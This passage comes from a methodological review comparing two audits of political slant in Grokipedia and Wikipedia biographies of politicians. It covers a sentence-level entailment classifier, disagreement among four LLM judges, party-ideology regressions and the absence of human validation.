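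The hypotheses are also risky. *Political DEBATE* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, recommends using it without further training only on short texts and with commonly understood labels. Single sentences are short enough, but the developers deliberately left broad labels such as "conservative" and "liberal" out of the training data because their meaning varies with context. They advise researchers to test for specific beliefs instead. Koch and Posztos use exactly those two labels in their hypotheses and report results for only one wording.

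The model did badly with labels of this sort in one outside test. Ncib (2025), in *Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology*, applied it to 13,304 sentences from British party manifestos that experts had labelled as economically left-wing, neutral or right-wing. Its F1 was about zero for left-wing sentences and 0.12 for right-wing ones. Averaged over whole manifestos, its scores correlated at −0.77 with the experts', so it tended to place more right-wing manifestos further left. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.97.

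That failure doesn't directly apply to the encyclopedia audit. Ncib's hypothesis was about economic ideology in a British setting, and changing the wording had a large effect on another entailment model in the same study. On the two encyclopedias, Political DEBATE's scores rise with politicians' voting records, so their direction is right. Still, the test shows that the model's scores need checking when the labels are this broad, and the audit could have included a few alternative wordings with little extra work.

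An earlier audit, *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026), had similar trouble with sentences. It compared the encyclopedias' articles on six topics, including abortion, gun control and climate change. A RoBERTa classifier trained on about 360,000 newspaper articles scored each sentence from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Most articles in both encyclopedias had average scores on the left, but Grokipedia's scored further right than Wikipedia's on all six topics.

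The examples they give cast doubt on the classifier's labels. It labelled a Grokipedia sentence left-wing for giving the death toll of the Sandy Hook school shooting and mentioning renewed calls for federal action. It labelled a Wikipedia sentence right-wing for reporting a philosopher's argument that people have a right to own guns. The sample of six article pairs is also very small. The finding that both encyclopedias lean left is the weaker of the two findings, because it depends on where a newspaper classifier's midpoint falls when it is applied to encyclopedic prose.

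### Four judges with one rubric

Vlahos and colleagues studied 1,394 politicians from 145 countries who had served in government between 2016 and 2023. They collected the politicians' articles from both encyclopedias on 26 March 2026 and gave them, one at a time, to four LLMs: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5. They included Grok to see whether it would be lenient towards Grokipedia, which Grok had written.

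The rubric's definition of neutrality follows Wikipedia's neutrality policy. After reading an article, the judge writes a short explanation and picks one of five labels for the article's stance towards the politician:

| Label | Value | Description in the rubric, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly biased against | −2 | Mostly negative framing |
| Somewhat biased against | −1 | Noticeable negative framing, but not dominant |
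| Fully neutral | 0 | No systematic slant, and a neutral tone throughout |
| Somewhat biased in favour | 1 | Noticeable positive framing, but not dominant |
| Strongly biased in favour | 2 | Mostly positive framing, with consistent praise |

The judges rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia's 29.7% of the time. The paper describes these figures as shares of articles, but they are averages across the four judges, whose ratings differed greatly. The next table shows the results for each judge. The average ratings are calculated from the paper's regressions.

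| Judge | Grokipedia articles called neutral | Wikipedia articles called neutral | Average rating, Grokipedia | Average rating, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| DeepSeek | 84.1% | 89.7% | 0.03 | −0.05 |

An auditor using only Claude would have reported that 85% of Grokipedia's articles were biased, while one using only DeepSeek would have reported 16%. Excluding Claude lowers the headline figures from 39% and 29.7% to about 24% and 18%.

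Vlahos and colleagues report that both encyclopedias portray politicians favourably overall, but for Wikipedia this conclusion depends entirely on one judge, Claude. All four judges' averages for Grokipedia are above zero. For Wikipedia, three of the four are slightly below zero, and only Claude's raises the overall average to 0.03.

All four judges rated Grokipedia's articles as neutral less often than Wikipedia's, and as more favourable to their subjects. Grok was one of the four, although its gap in neutral ratings was the smallest, at 4.4 percentage points. Vlahos and colleagues take Grok's ratings as a sign that the slant is in the articles and not in the judges. The ratings are good evidence against simple self-favouritism, but they don't rule out a bias that all four models share, such as one towards the style of Wikipedia, which typically appears a great deal in LLM training data.

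### Strictness and ranking

Overall, Claude called 25% of articles neutral and DeepSeek called 86.9% neutral. All four judges gave the same label to only 23.96% of articles. Even if they had ranked the articles identically, their different thresholds would have limited agreement to about 38%. They could have agreed on at most 25% of articles as neutral, because of Claude, and at most 13% as biased, because of DeepSeek.

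Other measures suggest that the judges differed more about where bias begins than about which articles were the most slanted. All four ratings were within one point of each other for 88% of articles. Claude and Grok rated very different numbers of articles neutral, but they had the highest agreement of any pair, with a weighted kappa of 0.62, which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha for the four judges was 0.403, about the same as among BABE's trained raters, though on a different task and scale.

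Claude's strictness doesn't fully explain its results, because it also found a larger gap between the two encyclopedias than the other judges did. Its odds of calling an article biased (the number called biased divided by the number called neutral) were three times as high for Grokipedia as for Wikipedia, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 times as high for the other judges. Vlahos and colleagues warn that an audit using only Grok and DeepSeek would probably underestimate the gap. That assumes Claude's estimate is more accurate, but Claude could equally be overreacting to something in Grokipedia's style.

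Article length may be part of the problem. Under the rubric, an article is "fully neutral" only if its tone is neutral throughout, and a longer article has more places where the tone could slip. Several earlier studies found that Grokipedia's articles are longer than Wikipedia's. Koch and Posztos checked whether length affected their result, but the regressions by Vlahos and colleagues don't include length.

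Vlahos and colleagues tested whether their definition of neutrality favoured Wikipedia, whose policy it came from. They deleted the definition from the prompt, kept the five labels and their descriptions, and had the judges rate 100 article pairs again. The label stayed the same in 86% of cases. This is reassuring about the definition's wording, but it also means that the definition had little effect on the labels. Ashkinaze and colleagues had also found little effect when they gave older models Wikipedia's policy. The judges seem to have applied their own ideas of neutrality, and if they learned those ideas partly from Wikipedia, deleting the definition wouldn't remove Wikipedia's advantage.

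### Which politicians come off well

Vlahos and colleagues used V-Party, a dataset in which political scientists score parties on their positions, to find out which politicians each encyclopedia favours. They gave each politician his or her party's scores on nine dimensions, then fitted linear regressions to estimate how the rating changes with one dimension while the other eight stay the same.

The table shows the change in an article's rating when a party's score is one standard deviation higher. It leaves out two dimensions that had no clear effect in either encyclopedia, and a star marks effects that chance could explain.

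| Party position | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Economically right-wing | +0.221 | −0.005* |
| Committed to political pluralism | +0.119 | +0.038* |
| Supports LGBT equality | −0.095 | +0.077 |
| Avoids populist rhetoric | −0.066 | −0.025* |
| Supports women's equality at work | −0.050 | +0.005* |
| Rejects claims of cultural superiority | −0.047 | −0.024* |
| Supports immigration | +0.026* | +0.036 |

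A separate regression on the difference between the two ratings shows the same pattern. For a politician from a party with average positions, Grokipedia's article is more favourable by 0.165 points. If the party is a standard deviation further right on economics, the gap grows to 0.39 points. If it is a standard deviation further left, Wikipedia's article is more favourable by 0.06 points. These effects are modest on a scale where one step is a whole point, but they are averages that include all the articles that lenient judges called neutral.

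The paper also reports that politicians' ideologies explain 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% of the variation in Wikipedia's. Those regressions include terms for the judges, so part of both figures comes from Claude giving higher ratings than the other judges. Grokipedia's larger ideology coefficients are better evidence that ideology matters more there.

Using party scores for individuals adds some error. For example, a moderate minister in a hard-right government gets the hard-right score. Vlahos and colleagues argue that such errors shouldn't favour any ideology, which seems reasonable. Random errors would tend to make the effects look smaller than they are.

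### Comparing the two audits

| | Koch and Posztos | Vlahos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 1,614 US Democrats and Republicans, past and present | 1,394 members of governments worldwide, 75 of them American |
| Unit of judgment | Sentence | Article |
| Instrument | One entailment classifier | Four LLM judges |
| What a score measures | Whether the author seems to support conservatives or liberals | Whether the article is biased for or against its subject |
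| Source of ideology scores | The politician's votes in Congress | Experts' ratings of the politician's party |

Both audits compare two articles about the same person, so a politician's actual record can't explain the difference by itself. The dates are also unlikely to matter much, because Koch and Posztos's results changed little between February and November. On the right of the spectrum, both audits find that the further right a politician is, the more Grokipedia's article differs from Wikipedia's. The shift is towards conservatives in one audit and towards the politician in the other.

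The percentages can't be compared. The 89% is the share of Republican biographies with a positive lean shift of any size, and two equally slanted encyclopedias would score about 50%. The 39% is the share of ratings in which a judge found noticeable bias in either direction, and a perfectly neutral encyclopedia would score 0%. Koch and Posztos draw no conclusions from either encyclopedia's lean alone, so their audit can't show which one is closer to neutral. Vlahos and colleagues report a bias rate for each encyclopedia, but the judges disagreed about those rates.

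The audits appear to conflict on left-wing politicians. Koch and Posztos found that Grokipedia moves the most liberal Democrats further left, and they suggest that Grok may write about politicians in the voice of their supporters. If so, left-wing politicians should get flattering articles too, but Vlahos and colleagues found that Grokipedia's articles on politicians from economically left-wing parties are close to neutral on average, and that support for LGBT equality lowers the rating.

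The conflict could come from the samples, since American legislators are a small and unusual part of the world's politicians, or from what the instruments measure. For example, a Grokipedia article might list a congresswoman's left-wing positions at length and follow each with a critic's objection. The classifier would probably find many sentences that seem to support liberals and some that seem to support conservatives, which resembles the pattern in the Democratic biographies, but this wouldn't mean that the author was on her side. An LLM judge reading the whole article could rate it as biased against her, and both scores would be defensible.

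A third study, *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026), measured praise directly, but only in the opening sections of articles. It used a small LLM, Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, to mark sentences in 395 article pairs as laudatory or focused on conflict. Vlahos and colleagues report that Grokipedia's pages on US politics contained more praise and less conflict than Wikipedia's, which fits their finding that Grokipedia is more favorable to politicians in general. This result would support the idea of writing in the supporters' voice only if the extra praise went to both parties.

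The most useful next step would be to run both instruments on the same articles. Koch and Posztos have published their data and code, so someone could give the four judges the biographies of, say, the 100 most liberal and 100 most conservative members of Congress. If the judges rated Grokipedia's articles on the liberals as favourable, the difference in samples would explain the conflict. If they rated them as unfavourable, the classifier's leftward shift would probably reflect the positions the articles describe. Showing a judge both articles on a politician together would also help, because it could use each to find facts that the other leaves out.

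### No human readers

Neither audit compared its slant scores with the judgments of human readers. Vlahos and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet verified how well their LLM judges agree with people. They checked 100 article pairs by hand, but only to confirm that the articles were about the right person.

Neither paper gives a reason, but for whole articles an obvious one is the work involved. Grokipedia's articles in the sample averaged about 6,500 words, or roughly half an hour of reading, so one person would need about 50 hours to read 100 of them, plus more time for Wikipedia's versions. Readers might also disagree, since those in Wessel and colleagues' study agreed only weakly about one-sided coverage in much shorter news articles. Still, 85% and 16% are so far apart that a few dozen articles could show whether Claude's or DeepSeek's judgments are closer to those of ordinary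 readers.

Sentences take far less work to label. At the pace of BABE's trained raters, one person could label 400 in ten hours. Koch and Posztos write that only sentence-level annotation can separate taking sides from describing positions. Raters could mark each sentence as one or the other without knowing which encyclopedia it came from. Pairs that report the same event, like the two DeWine sentences, would be the most informative. Without such labels, it is unclear whether the extra slope of 0.227 comes from partisan framing, fuller coverage of politicians' positions, or both.
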